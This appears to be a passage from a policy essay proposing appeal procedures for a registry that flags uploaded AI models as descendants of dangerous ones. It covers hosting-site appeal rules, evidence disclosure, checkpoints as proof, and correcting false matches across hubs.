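The hosting sites already have appeal procedures, though none is designed for statistical evidence. According to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary of the August 2026 policy by the commercial archive ConductAtlas, Hugging Face can disable content or suspend an account, and a user who disagrees can send a complaint to the company's legal address. Users in the European Union who remain dissatisfied can take the dispute outside the company (ConductAtlas, *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right*). GitHub's *Appeal and Reinstatement* page lets users ask for reinstatement or send additional information.

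A registry could borrow the deadline in Hugging Face's copyright procedure. If the uploader files a valid counter-notification, the company informs the person who complained, who then has 14 US business days to take legal action. Under a similar rule, a registry that put a hold on a model would have to confirm the match by a set date or lift the hold.

A developer needs to know the evidence behind a match to respond to it. The registry should disclose the name of the test, the suspect model's score, the scores of its harmless siblings, the threshold and the date it set the threshold. If the test uses planted prompts, the registry can't reveal them without making them useless, so an independent examiner would have to rerun the test and report the result to both sides.

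The developer can offer saved checkpoints, training logs and the data. These are good evidence because if a run started from the plain base, its initial error should match the base's error on the new data, and an early checkpoint should be close to the base. If the developer still has the training script, the examiner could repeat the run and compare the result with the suspect model.

Many uploaders won't have any of this. A hobbyist may have deleted the intermediate files, or merged two models from other people without knowing where they came from. Some uploaders will have abandoned their accounts and never see the question. The registry shouldn't treat silence as an admission, and the burden of proof should stay with whoever claims the match. An uploader who unknowingly merged in a dangerous model has still published a descendant of it, so the match may be correct even if the uploader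 did nothing wrong. A hub could then remove the file without suspending the account.

When an appeal succeeds, the registry must restore the model and send the correction to every hub that copied the entry, because a mistake on a shared list can block the model everywhere at once. The registry should also add the model to its set of harmless siblings, since it is the kind of model the test gets wrong, and recheck other matches from the same uploader or training recipe. If several of those matches are also false, it should suspend the threshold until it has measured the error rate on new models.
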